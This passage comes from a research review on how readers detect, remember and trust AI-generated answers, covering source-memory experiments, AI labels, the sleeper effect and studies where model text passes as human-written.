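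The invented example from the previous section shows how much this skill helps someone decide whether to check an answer. In it, models are wrong 10% of the time and people 4%, a check costs 1, and an answer is equally likely to come from either. If readers judge the author from style with the accuracy Russell and colleagues measured, their verdicts change the decision as follows.

| Reader and verdict | Chance that a model wrote it | Check when a wrong answer costs more than |
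|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before judging the style | 50% | 14.3 |
| Non-user: "a model wrote this" | 52% | 14.0 |
| Non-user: "a person wrote this" | 47% | 14.6 |
| Frequent user: "a model wrote this" | 96% | 10.3 |
| Frequent user: "a person wrote this" | 7% | 22.6 |

People who often use language models can tell that a model wrote an answer almost as well as if it were labeled. Non-users' guesses are almost useless, but because non-users feel sure of them, they may act on them anyway.

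### The wrong clues

Most people fail to recognize a model's writing because they look for the wrong signs. Non-users in the American study took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while frequent users knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-users also thought that people write more grammatically than models, when the reverse is true. They attributed anything in a neutral tone to AI, and so mistook the work of many human journalists for a model's.

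The readers of dating profiles relied on similar cues. According to Zaitsu and colleagues' summary, 40% of their explanations concerned content, such as stories about family, 28% concerned grammar, including the use of "I", and 24% concerned tone, such as warmth. A model can produce all of these on request. In an article by Stanford HAI, a research institute, Hancock concluded that a model can come across as "more human than human" by matching such assumptions.

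These readers have even fewer clues in an answer box. A paragraph on whether to wake a child with a head injury has no family stories and no "I", whether a person or a model wrote it. Good medical leaflets also normally have the sober tone that made non-users suspicious of journalists.

Detection studies may also overestimate how often readers notice AI text, because they tell people to look for it. Ramos's review includes an experiment in which 21 women chatted with either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. The sample is tiny, but people using a search engine are more like the second group, because nobody has asked them to consider who wrote what they're reading.

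People sometimes become suspicious without prompting, and some Amazon reviewers complain that a book reads like AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* does not establish whether these reviewers have recognised a model's prose or are wrongly accusing human authors, and the studies above suggest that both happen.

### What searchers notice

No published study appears to have asked people about AI answers on live pages soon after they saw them in their own searches. The closest evidence comes from browsing records, a laboratory eye-tracking study and an experiment with mock search pages.

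Unlike surveys, browsing records show whether an AI answer was on the page. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of records from 900 US adults and found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. The records can't show what people thought they were reading in the other 99%. Some surely knew that a model wrote the answer and were content with it.

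In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people, most of them young and highly educated, ten search tasks on copies of Google's results pages. Participants spent an average of 27 seconds looking at the AI Overview and 15 seconds on the ordinary results, though the ordinary results contained 2.8 times as many words. The researchers measured gaze on the AI Overview as a whole and did not report whether anyone looked at its label. Afterwards they asked participants whether the AI Overview or the ordinary results were more trustworthy. Because they named the AI Overview in the question, the replies can't show who had already noticed that it was AI-generated.

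Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) came closest to asking this directly in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 US adults an imitation search results page about a disputed health topic, such as raw milk or fluoride in tap water. The page included a model-written summary under the heading "AI Overview" for 1,608 of them and no summary for the other 396. When later asked whether the results had contained an AI summary, 387 people (19%) answered incorrectly.

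That total includes both people who missed a summary and people who remembered one that wasn't there. The follow-up questions help separate the two groups, because the researchers asked them only of people who said they had noticed and read the summary. Of the 1,608 people who were shown a summary, 1,214 said they had done both. At most a quarter missed it, since some of the other 394 noticed it but didn't read it. The share who said they had noticed and read it was 78% when it was at the top of the page and 73% when it was in the middle, so its position made little difference.

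A quarter is far fewer than the 65% of German readers who could not name the source, but the American question was easier because it mentioned AI and needed only a yes or no. People with no memory of a summary could guess correctly. If they guessed at random, there were about twice as many of them as wrong answers, or 39% of the sample. In real life, nobody prompts readers with the words "AI summary."

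Xu, Dash and colleagues kept the people who answered wrongly in their main analysis, partly because the label was in small type and partly because those who failed to recognise the summary had not simply skipped the page. They spent an average of 91 seconds on it, compared with 101 seconds for those who did recognise the summary. One participant wrote in afterwards to explain that they had made the mistake because they were concentrating on other parts of the page, not on how the content came to be there.

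## Do people remember later which information came from a model?

People often use an answer some time after they read it. A parent who reads about head injuries on Monday may need the advice on Friday. By then, the "AI Overview" label can help only if it changed what the parent believed on Monday or if the parent still remembers the label. Psychologists distinguish source memory, which is remembering where one learned something, from item memory, which is remembering the thing itself.

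### How people work out where a memory came from

The standard theory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). It holds that a memory usually carries no record of its source, so people infer the source by comparing the memory's features with those they expect from each possible source. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell give the example of imagined events, which people usually remember with less visual detail than events they saw. Someone with a vivid memory therefore concludes that the event happened. This usually works, but some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so people occasionally mistake a dream for something that happened.

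People mostly judge where a memory came from quickly and without noticing. They reason more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. For instance, a person who clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may recall that Frank was out of town that week, and so reject the memory. Johnson and Mitchell also say that people confuse sources more often when they were distracted while learning the information, when they have little time to think about where it came from, and when the sources are similar. Children and older adults have more trouble than students do, especially with similar sources.

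An AI answer box meets several of these conditions. It sits on the same page as the ordinary results and uses the same sober prose, and a worried parent is thinking about the child, not the page. A chatbot should be easier to remember as a source, because the reader typed a question to it and watched a reply appear. The framework predicts that people will confuse an answer box with the hospital page below it more often than they confuse a chatbot with a hospital. The experiments below test only parts of this prediction.

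### Separating memory from guessing

Researchers can't measure source memory by counting correct answers, because people who have forgotten a source still guess, and some guesses are right. Many researchers therefore use a multinomial processing tree model, which breaks each response into steps and estimates how likely each step is. Suppose that people read some statements by a model and some by human authors, and later see them again mixed with new ones. For each statement they say whether it is old or new and, if old, who wrote it. For a statement by the model, the steps are:

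1. The person recognises the statement, with probability D.
2. If they recognise it, they also remember the source, with probability d, and answer "model".
3. If they recognise it but don't remember the source, they guess "model" with probability a.
4. If they don't recognise it, they may still guess that it is old, with probability b, and then guess a source as well.

If people remember both sources equally well, then of the statements they recognise, they attribute to the model a share d + (1 − d)a of the model's statements and (1 − d)a of the human ones. These shares differ by d. Three invented groups of readers show why this matters.

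| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's statements attributed to the model | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Human statements attributed to the model | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Source memory (d) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Guessing "model" (a) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Groups 1 and 3 both name the source of 60% of the model's statements correctly, but group 3 remembers no sources and guesses "model" more often than not. Group 2 scores best on the model's statements but remembers no more than group 1. The test includes new statements so that researchers can measure how often people claim to recognise something they never saw, which helps them estimate D and b.

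### Encyclopedias and chatbots

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, used a model of this kind to test whether people spontaneously sort online information into AI and human sources. They asked 101 native German speakers, aged 18 to 50, to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. Participants first read short descriptions of six websites. Three had AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia, but the researchers didn't point out this grouping. Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified screenshot of a randomly chosen site. The trivia was obscure enough that most people couldn't tell whether it was true. After an unrelated task, participants took a surprise test containing the 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each statement, they either said it was new or picked the website where they had seen it.

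In this design, wrong answers are informative too. Someone who saw "Volleyball was invented in Massachusetts" on ChatGPT may forget the website but remember that it was an AI, so they might wrongly choose Gemini but wouldn't choose Wikipedia. If people's mistakes fall in the right category of website more often than guessing would produce, they have remembered the category. The tree therefore has one step for remembering the exact website and another for remembering only its category.

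Participants remembered the statements well (D was 0.79). Their estimated memory was 0.00 for the AI category (standard error 0.06) and 0.12 for the human category (standard error 0.05). The human estimate is clearly above zero, but both are too imprecise to show that people remember human sources better than AI ones. The estimates imply roughly the following average answers.

| Where 42 statements came from | Attributed to an AI site | Attributed to a human site | Called new |
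|---|---|---|---|
| AI websites | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Human websites | 16 | 21 | 5 |
| Nowhere (new statements) | 2 | 2 | 38 |

Participants were very good at recognizing what they had read before, but they attributed statements from the AI websites to human websites almost as often as to AI ones.

Metzger and colleagues caution that participants may not have paid attention to sources, since they hardly remembered the specific websites either (estimates were 0.01 for the AI sites and 0.05 for the human ones). If so, the result is weak evidence about AI in particular, because people who ignore sources will forget any category of source. The task also gave participants no reason to care about the source, since nothing depended on whether the trivia was true. Metzger and colleagues planned a follow-up with an American sample and more prominent sources. If memory for the AI category stayed near zero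 there, inattention would be a less likely explanation.

### Whose idea was it?

*The AI Memory Gap* tested memory over a longer interval, but for people's own work rather than answers they had read. The 184 participants, from the United States and Britain, came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote one sentence explaining each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot, whose words they had to paste in. About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea had come from them or the AI, and whether the wording had.

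| Idea from | Sentence from | Idea's source named correctly | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 |

When the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote it up, people named the idea's source correctly only 37.7% of the time. This is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so they were usually claiming the AI's ideas as their own. The odds of a correct answer were about 12 to 1 for people who did everything themselves and about 0.6 to 1 in this mixed condition, a drop of 95%. People hadn't forgotten the work itself, since they recognised 97.3% of these sentences.

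The source monitoring framework offers a likely explanation. The test showed people the sentence but not the original idea, so those who recognised their own phrasing, or remembered composing it, had good reason to think the idea was theirs too. When asked how they had decided, 58% of participants mentioned the writing style, such as its tone or whether the English was British or American.

Participants had little sense of how often they were wrong. In the worst condition, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and it was less than one point higher when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end, they overestimated how many sources they had named correctly, by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

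A reader of a health answer has no reason to think that they wrote it, so the most striking error in this experiment can't simply carry over to search. The closest everyday case is probably passing on an answer in one's own words. König and colleagues had German participants do this when they asked them to write a WhatsApp message about a nutrition text, combining an AI's information with their own sentences. If they remember those messages the way participants in this experiment remembered their work, some of them will later think they already knew the advice.

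### Labels that people saw and then forgot

Research on advertising comes closer to testing memory for a label on somebody else's text. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students 80 claims about invented brands. Half of the claims had a red label reading "Advertisement" and half a blue one naming a fictitious independent testing institute. The label appeared one second before the claim, and the students had to rate each claim's credibility based on its content and source, so probably few of them missed the labels. They then spent about ten minutes memorising digits before a surprise memory test. In a second experiment with 111 students, a third of the claims had no label.

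Half of the claims in each experiment were plausible, for example that some glucose tablets did well in a standardised test. The rest were implausible, for example that only one brand of cornflakes makes breakfast irresistible. Students recognised the claims well (D was between 0.74 and 0.83), but their estimated memory for where the claims came from was poor.

| Label | Kind of claim | Source memory, experiment 1 | Source memory, experiment 2 |
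|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Plausible | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Advertisement | Implausible | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Testing institute | Plausible | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Testing institute | Implausible | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| None | Plausible | – | 0.04 |
| None | Implausible | – | 0.00 |

Even in the best case, students remembered the label on little more than a third of the claims they recognised. Remembering 80 labels is much harder than remembering one, so someone who looks up a single question may do better. But the labels were bright, the students were concentrating, and the delay lasted minutes, not days.

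When the students had forgotten a label, they tended to guess that implausible claims came from advertising and plausible ones from the institute. This is sensible outside the laboratory, because advertisements do contain more silly claims, but it favours advertisers whose claims sound reasonable. It should favour language models for the same reason. A model's advice on concussion reads like a hospital leaflet, so a parent who has forgotten the label will probably guess that it came from a hospital. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Fragale and Heath with a similar result. People who had heard an urban myth about contaminated food several times, and so presumably believed it more, were more likely to say they had read it in *Consumer Reports* than in a tabloid.

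The students remembered which statements came from the institute at least as well as they remembered which came from the advertisements, the untrustworthy source. Bell and colleagues explain this with an idea from Nadarevic and Erdfelder, that people remember the sources that best indicate whether a statement is true. In one of Nadarevic and Erdfelder's experiments, all of Hans's statements were true, none of Paul's were, and half of Fritz's were. Participants correctly attributed statements to Hans and Paul more often than to Fritz. A model that is usually right but sometimes wrong may be similarly forgettable. A label saying that AI "may include mistakes" gives readers no clear reason to believe or reject a statement, although a good model is right far more often than Fritz was.

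### Facts lose their source more easily than opinions

People also remember the source of an opinion better than the source of a fact. *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts* (Mirny and Spiller, 2025) reports 13 experiments with 7,510 people. Participants saw pictures of named people, each stating some facts and some opinions, and later matched the claims to the faces. In the first experiment, they chose the right face for 46.8% of opinions ("Chocolate ice cream tastes better than zucchini") and 34.3% of facts ("Aristotle was a Greek philosopher"). Later experiments used reviews of flats and books, and claims about an invented disease, and found a smaller gap, mostly three to five percentage points.

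Mirny and Spiller suggest that opinions tell us something about the person who holds them, which strengthens the link between claim and speaker. They tested this by changing how much a claim revealed about the speaker. Participants remembered the source of facts about the speaker's own life as well as they remembered the source of opinions. When the speaker was only repeating someone else's opinions, the advantage over facts fell to one point, which chance could explain.

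If this is right, people would probably have trouble remembering that information came from an AI answer box, because the box mostly states facts, repeats what other pages say, and gives no information about itself. But the evidence is indirect, since Mirny and Spiller's main experiments used human faces as sources. Three further experiments found no difference between facts and opinions. One of these used media organisations, which are more like search results than faces are, and participants matched only about 27% of either kind of claim to the correct source.

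### The sleeper effect

If a label was a reader's reason for doubting a claim, the reader might start to believe the claim after forgetting the label. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces it to research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield showed some soldiers an army propaganda film and asked about their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks.

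Hovland's group first suggested that the soldiers had forgotten the film's suspect source. But in later experiments, participants could still name the untrustworthy source when asked. Hovland and Weiss proposed that the source stays in memory but stops coming to mind together with the message. The same could happen with AI labels. A parent might correctly say who wrote the advice about concussion if asked, but not think of it on Friday when deciding what to do. If so, memory tests overstate how much people use what they remember about sources.

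The effect was hard to reproduce. In 1973 two reviewers, Capon and Hulbert, thought researchers should stop looking for it because it was so unreliable. Kumkale and Albarracín later combined 72 data sets with an average delay of 18 days. Messages that came with a reason for doubt, such as an untrustworthy source or a disclaimer, became 0.08 standard deviations more persuasive. But people who had received no message moved in the same direction by the same amount, so the increase can't be attributed to the messages. Messages from trustworthy sources became 0.21 standard deviations less persuasive.

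Over time, then, the advantage of a trusted source shrinks, mainly because people become less convinced by its message. Psychologists call this a relative sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, people would become more convinced by the doubted message, by more than opinions shift without any message. On average, Kumkale and Albarracín found only the relative kind. The typical study had only 27 people in the group that received a reason for doubt, too few to detect a small effect, and results varied widely. The doubted message became more persuasive over time when it was strong and the reason for doubt had at first cancelled its effect, when people knew or cared about the topic, and when the reason for doubt came after the message.

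The advertising experiments follow the relative pattern. In Bell and colleagues' first experiment, students rated plausible claims on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated claims labelled as advertisements 0.66 at first and 0.64 ten minutes later, while their ratings of claims from the testing institute fell from 1.37 to 0.91. The gap narrowed because the students gave the institute less credit, presumably having forgotten which claims were its own.

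A sleeper effect also requires a label that lowers belief at first, because forgetting the label can only restore influence that the label removed. AI labels don't always lower belief. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot moved people's views on a policy by 13.1 points out of 100 with an AI label and by 12.6 without one, although nearly everyone remembered the label.

Persuasion by AI also fades considerably over time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured the attitudes of 2,782 people again after a typical delay of ten months. Conversations with an AI had initially shifted their views by 12.9 percentage points, of which 1.9 remained. For human persuaders, the shift fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The study measured attitudes, not facts about concussion, but its results suggest that any gain from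 people forgetting the label would be much smaller than the general decline in persuasion.

Later belief depends on more than source memory, because people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. In an experiment with 291 people, *You won't believe it!* found this effect for claims from clickbait headlines, even when it was obvious that the claims had come from clickbait. The effect was smaller than for ordinary statements. A reader who remembers that an answer came from a model may therefore still find it more convincing the second time.

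A weak argument can gain influence over time if people still regard its source as credible, according to research co-written by Albarracín and described in the University of Illinois' *‘Sleeper effect’ accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources*. A weak AI answer might gain influence in the same way with someone who remembers only that they "saw it on Google", because they trust the source they remember.

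### What can a label do if people see it only once?

A label can be useful even if readers later forget it. A parent who sees that a model wrote some health advice can call a nurse right away, and after that it doesn't matter whether they remember the label. A label can also shape what people believe as they read, and that belief may outlast their memory of the label. The best evidence for this comes from *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), in which 435 participants read an invented news report where one source made a claim and another later retracted it. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. When participants learned the source before reading each statement, its credibility affected how much they still agreed with the original claim at the end. When they learned the source only after reading the statement,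 its credibility made no difference, even though they knew the source by the time they judged the claim.

This suggests that people build a source's credibility into their understanding of a text as they read and don't revise that understanding later. That explanation fits only partly with the sleeper studies, in which a reason for doubt given after the text often worked at first and then lost its effect. But on either account, a notice after the text is less likely to have a lasting effect than one before it. Google's health warning and the note about ChatGPT in König and colleagues' experiment both came after the text.

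Labels matter more when people see the information again somewhere else. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises this problem for warnings on fake news, because a reader who saw the warning may later receive the same article from a friend without it. The same problem arises when somebody copies an AI answer into a message. The reader then has to remember either the label or the doubt it raised.

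Forgetting a source does less harm when people realise that they have forgotten it than when they falsely remember a good one. In the earlier invented example, a parent who knows that they have forgotten the source should check the advice only slightly less readily than one who remembers that a model wrote it. But a parent who wrongly remembers reading it on a hospital page will skip checks that are worth making. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* were often confident about the wrong source, and the students who judged product claims tended to attribute the plausible ones to the trustworthy institute.

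No study so far appears to have labelled AI answers and then measured what readers believed days later. Metzger and colleagues measured source memory but not belief, and their websites had no explicit AI labels. Bell and colleagues measured both, but for advertisements and after ten minutes. An experiment could fill this gap by giving people right and wrong AI answers, with or without a label, and asking them a week later what they believed and where they thought they had read it. Including wrong answers would show whether readers who had forgotten the label became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just more likely to believe both.

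## What do people believe when a model's answer passes for a person's?

Readers who miss or forget an AI label are in much the same position as readers who never saw one, and will probably assume that a person wrote the text. Researchers create this situation by showing people a model's text with no source, or under a person's name, and then asking what they believe.

### Changing the words and changing the name

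A model's answer can affect readers differently from a person's because the words differ, and because readers who know the source may trust the answer more or less. To separate these effects, researchers either hide the source and compare the texts, or keep the text the same and change the stated source. If every model text is labeled as AI and every human text as human, researchers can't tell which effect caused a difference in trust. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) make this point about research on portraits in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, and so varied the true source and the stated source independently.

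Whether people know the source can change which message they prefer. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) describes a study by Karinshak and colleagues of messages encouraging vaccination. People who didn't know the source rated messages by the model GPT-3 above real ones from the CDC, the US public health agency. When the researchers named the sources, people preferred the CDC's.

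Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same split in a survey of 142 people. Each participant read health information that came from either professionals or a model, and that was labelled as a professional's or as AI's regardless of its real source. Participants trusted the model's text more than the professionals' text, and they trusted text labelled as a professional's more than text labelled as AI's. If the two effects add up, people put the most trust in a model's text that they believe a professional wrote. But these ratings don't show whether people trusted sound information more than unsound information.

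### Medical advice with no name on it

A study of medical advice, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), did include poor answers. The researchers took 150 patients' questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

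Four physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, giving 3 points for yes, 2 for maybe and 1 for no. The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% counted as low accuracy. GPT-3 is several generations old, so these shares are out of date, but it still matters whether readers could tell the high-accuracy answers from the low-accuracy ones.

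In one experiment, 98 people couldn't tell whether a doctor or an AI had written the answers they read. Each person read ten answers. They identified the author correctly for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the model's accurate answers and 50% of its inaccurate ones. Their average confidence was about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In another experiment, 96 people rated answers without being asked about the source or told what it was.

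| | Doctors' answers | Model, high accuracy | Model, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

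People rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to act on them. Chance could explain the differences in the last three rows.

The readers could still detect some difference in quality, though. Treating the 95% and 87% in the table as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a d' of about 0.52 and a c of about −1.39. They had about half the discernment of the two invented readers in the first section, and their threshold for accepting answers was very lenient. These figures are rough because they pool everyone's judgments.

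The grading may also make the readers look worse than they were. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes" scored 9, so it counted as low accuracy although nobody had called it wrong. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues later had six other physicians grade the model's and the doctors' answers without knowing which were which, and they found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Physicians who knew the source rated the model's answers lower on all three, so the label affected the grades that this study used to define accuracy. Some of the low-accuracy answers would probably have passed a blind grading, and lay readers who accepted them may have been right.

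The doctors' answers weren't a strong standard of comparison either. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors post on such forums voluntarily and probably aim to be useful rather than thorough. One reply, about taping fingers for American football, misspells "circulation". Participants understood the model's answers better, which may be part of why they rated those answers higher. Participants also only imagined being the patient, and someone with a real symptom might read more critically.

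Shekar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with newer models, which share the same basic design and still make things up. In the more recent puzzle experiment by Fabio and colleagues, people judging ready-made answers could barely tell right ones from wrong ones. That result may not fully apply to medical answers, because puzzles with a tempting wrong solution are unusually hard and medical readers may have some relevant knowledge.

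### When the hidden model is on the side of the truth

Hiding the source can also make people more willing to accept accurate information. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Most then debated it for three rounds with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, which had instructions to weaken the belief. A control group talked to the model about their experiences with the fire department.

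The researchers told some debaters that their partner was an AI and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, they delayed replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only in office hours. For both groups, a second copy of the model rewrote the replies to sound human, so that only the label would differ.

In the control group, confidence in the conspiracy theory rose by 0.8 points. It fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were debating an AI, and by about 12.9 among those who thought their partner was human. The human label lowered belief by 13.8 points more than the control conversation and by 5.9 points more than the AI label. With the human label, 18% of people ended up doubting the theory (below the midpoint of the scale), compared with 12% with the AI label and under 1% in the control group.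 The gap between 18% and 12% could be due to chance.

Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would find it easier to be corrected by a machine because it doesn't look down on anyone or take sides. Instead, participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for about 3.9 of the 5.9 points. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, so some may have rated their partner as neutral because they had changed their minds.

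The weakest part of the study is that it left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those given the human label. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, and people equally hard to persuade remained in the AI group. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, the advantage of the human label would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, it would shrink to 1.7, a difference chance could easily produce. An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues used nearly the same method on conspiracy theories of all kinds and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on questions about their own health, and that the public had become more suspicious of AI by the time of their study.

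If the result holds and the model's arguments were sound, people who knew that a model wrote them ended up with less accurate beliefs about the vaccine than people who didn't. But hiding the source would probably have made unsound arguments more persuasive too. Ballot and colleagues point out that this gives people with bad intentions a reason to conceal that a model wrote their messages.

### Suspicion also falls on people

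Readers who know that some texts come from a model, but not which ones, may start to doubt writing by people. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with Airbnb host profiles. People had written every profile, so any loss of trust was in human writing.

Jakesch and colleagues told one group that an AI had written all the profiles and another that the hosts had. Both groups gave the hosts the same average trust rating, 66.6 out of 100. Another 197 people believed that the set was mixed, and they trusted a host less the more strongly they suspected that the profile was AI-written. People distrust text they think is AI-written only when they believe it is mixed with human-written text, a pattern the researchers call the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

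Suspicion and distrust could have gone together in that group because people doubt that hosts they already dislike wrote their own profiles. A further experiment with 208 people addressed this by randomly assigning what participants believed about 30 profiles, 15 that most readers had thought looked machine-written and 15 that most had thought looked human. The averages below are derived from the published analysis.

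| What participants believed | Trust in machine-looking profiles | Trust in human-looking profiles |
|---|---|---|
| The hosts wrote all the profiles | 71.1 | 69.3 |
| Some are AI-written, with no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| Some are AI-written, and labels identify them | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Some are AI-written, and participants guess which before rating | 66.2 | 69.4 |

When nobody had mentioned AI, readers trusted the machine-looking profiles slightly more than the others, so the style itself was not off-putting. Once they believed that AI had written some of the profiles and people the rest, they trusted the machine-looking ones less. Without labels, average trust across both kinds of profile didn't fall (70.2 before readers believed this and 70.9 after). Readers had only shifted some of their trust from one kind of human writing to another. Average trust was lowest, at 67.8, when participants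 first had to guess who wrote each profile.

Readers took a colloquial style and personal details as signs of a human writer, and impersonal lists of information as signs of AI. Suspicion of AI could therefore make them doubt accurate writing by people. A good hospital page on head injuries is impersonal and probably contains a list, so if searchers became generally suspicious, they might doubt it more than a chatty and less reliable personal blog.

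These results apply only in part to factual answers. Participants were judging whether a stranger would be a good host. They complained that AI-written profiles lacked emotion or that hosts who used AI were lazy, but rarely that the profiles were inaccurate. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that later studies found similar losses of trust in chats, online dating and email, where readers also judge a person by the text and expect effort or warmth that they wouldn't expect from a help page.

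People also seem not to suspect AI use unless something prompts them to. In an experiment described in University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, participants judged the senders of personal messages. Some were told that a human had written the messages, some that an AI had, some that it could be either, and some were told nothing. Those who knew about the AI called the senders lazy and insincere, while those told nothing judged the senders as favourably as those who believed a human had written the messages. Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* adds that frequent users of AI were no more suspicious by default. One of the researchers, Molnar, told PsyPost in *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* that people generally treat such messages as fully human-written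 unless something discloses the AI.

Readers of search results may therefore trust a model's answer as much as a person's until it occurs to them that AI could have written it. After that, they may trust both the model's answer and some human-written pages less, because most readers can't tell the two apart.

### When the name makes no difference

In other experiments, the stated source hardly affected what people believed. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,223 Americans in total. ChatGPT wrote misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. One article cited an invented professor who had supposedly shown, at an invented conference, that tax incentives raise innovation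 by 30%. The byline was either "Alex Kennedy" or "ChatGPT", and the instructions repeated it twice in bold.

Readers then rated how much they agreed with statements about the policy. They agreed more after reading a misleading article than after a harmless one, whoever the supposed author was. In both experiments, the articles were more persuasive under ChatGPT's name, the reverse of the result for conspiracy theories, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.16 and p = 0.20). Combining the two experiments gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the data don't prove that the bylines were equally persuasive, but they make it unlikely that a human name gave the false claims a large advantage.

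Research on political messages has found something similar. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that these arguments moved people's views by almost 10 points on average. Whether the label named an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the labels.

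Labels often change what people think of the source and less often what they think of the claim, which helps reconcile these results with the earlier ones. Chang and colleagues gave 480 smokers accurate messages written by ChatGPT about lesser-known harms of smoking, and attributed them either to AI or to a group of experts and writers. The smokers found the experts more credible, but they rated their own health risks and their intention to quit similarly under both labels. Chang and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing intentions.

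Disclosing AI use reliably hurts the reputation of whoever used it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which admitting to AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. But for a reader deciding what to do about a child's head injury, belief in the advice matters more than opinions of its author. On belief, the conspiracy study is the exception among the experiments above. It concerned strong beliefs about health and involved a debate, and either feature may make people care more about who is speaking. Reading an answer box on a health question also involves strong beliefs about health, but no debate.

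### Believing more, or judging better?

Few of these experiments can show whether hiding the source makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The economics articles were all misleading, the smoking messages were all accurate, and the chatbot in the conspiracy study argued only against conspiracy theories. Each study shows how readily people accept one kind of content, but testing how well they tell right from wrong requires both kinds under the same source labels.

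Spearing and colleagues describe a study that used both true and false tweets. People recognised true tweets more accurately when a model had written them than when a human had, but they recognised false tweets less accurately. This pattern is consistent with a lower threshold for believing the model's tweets. Spearing and colleagues mention that this may be because model-written text is easier to read and people mistake ease of reading for accuracy.

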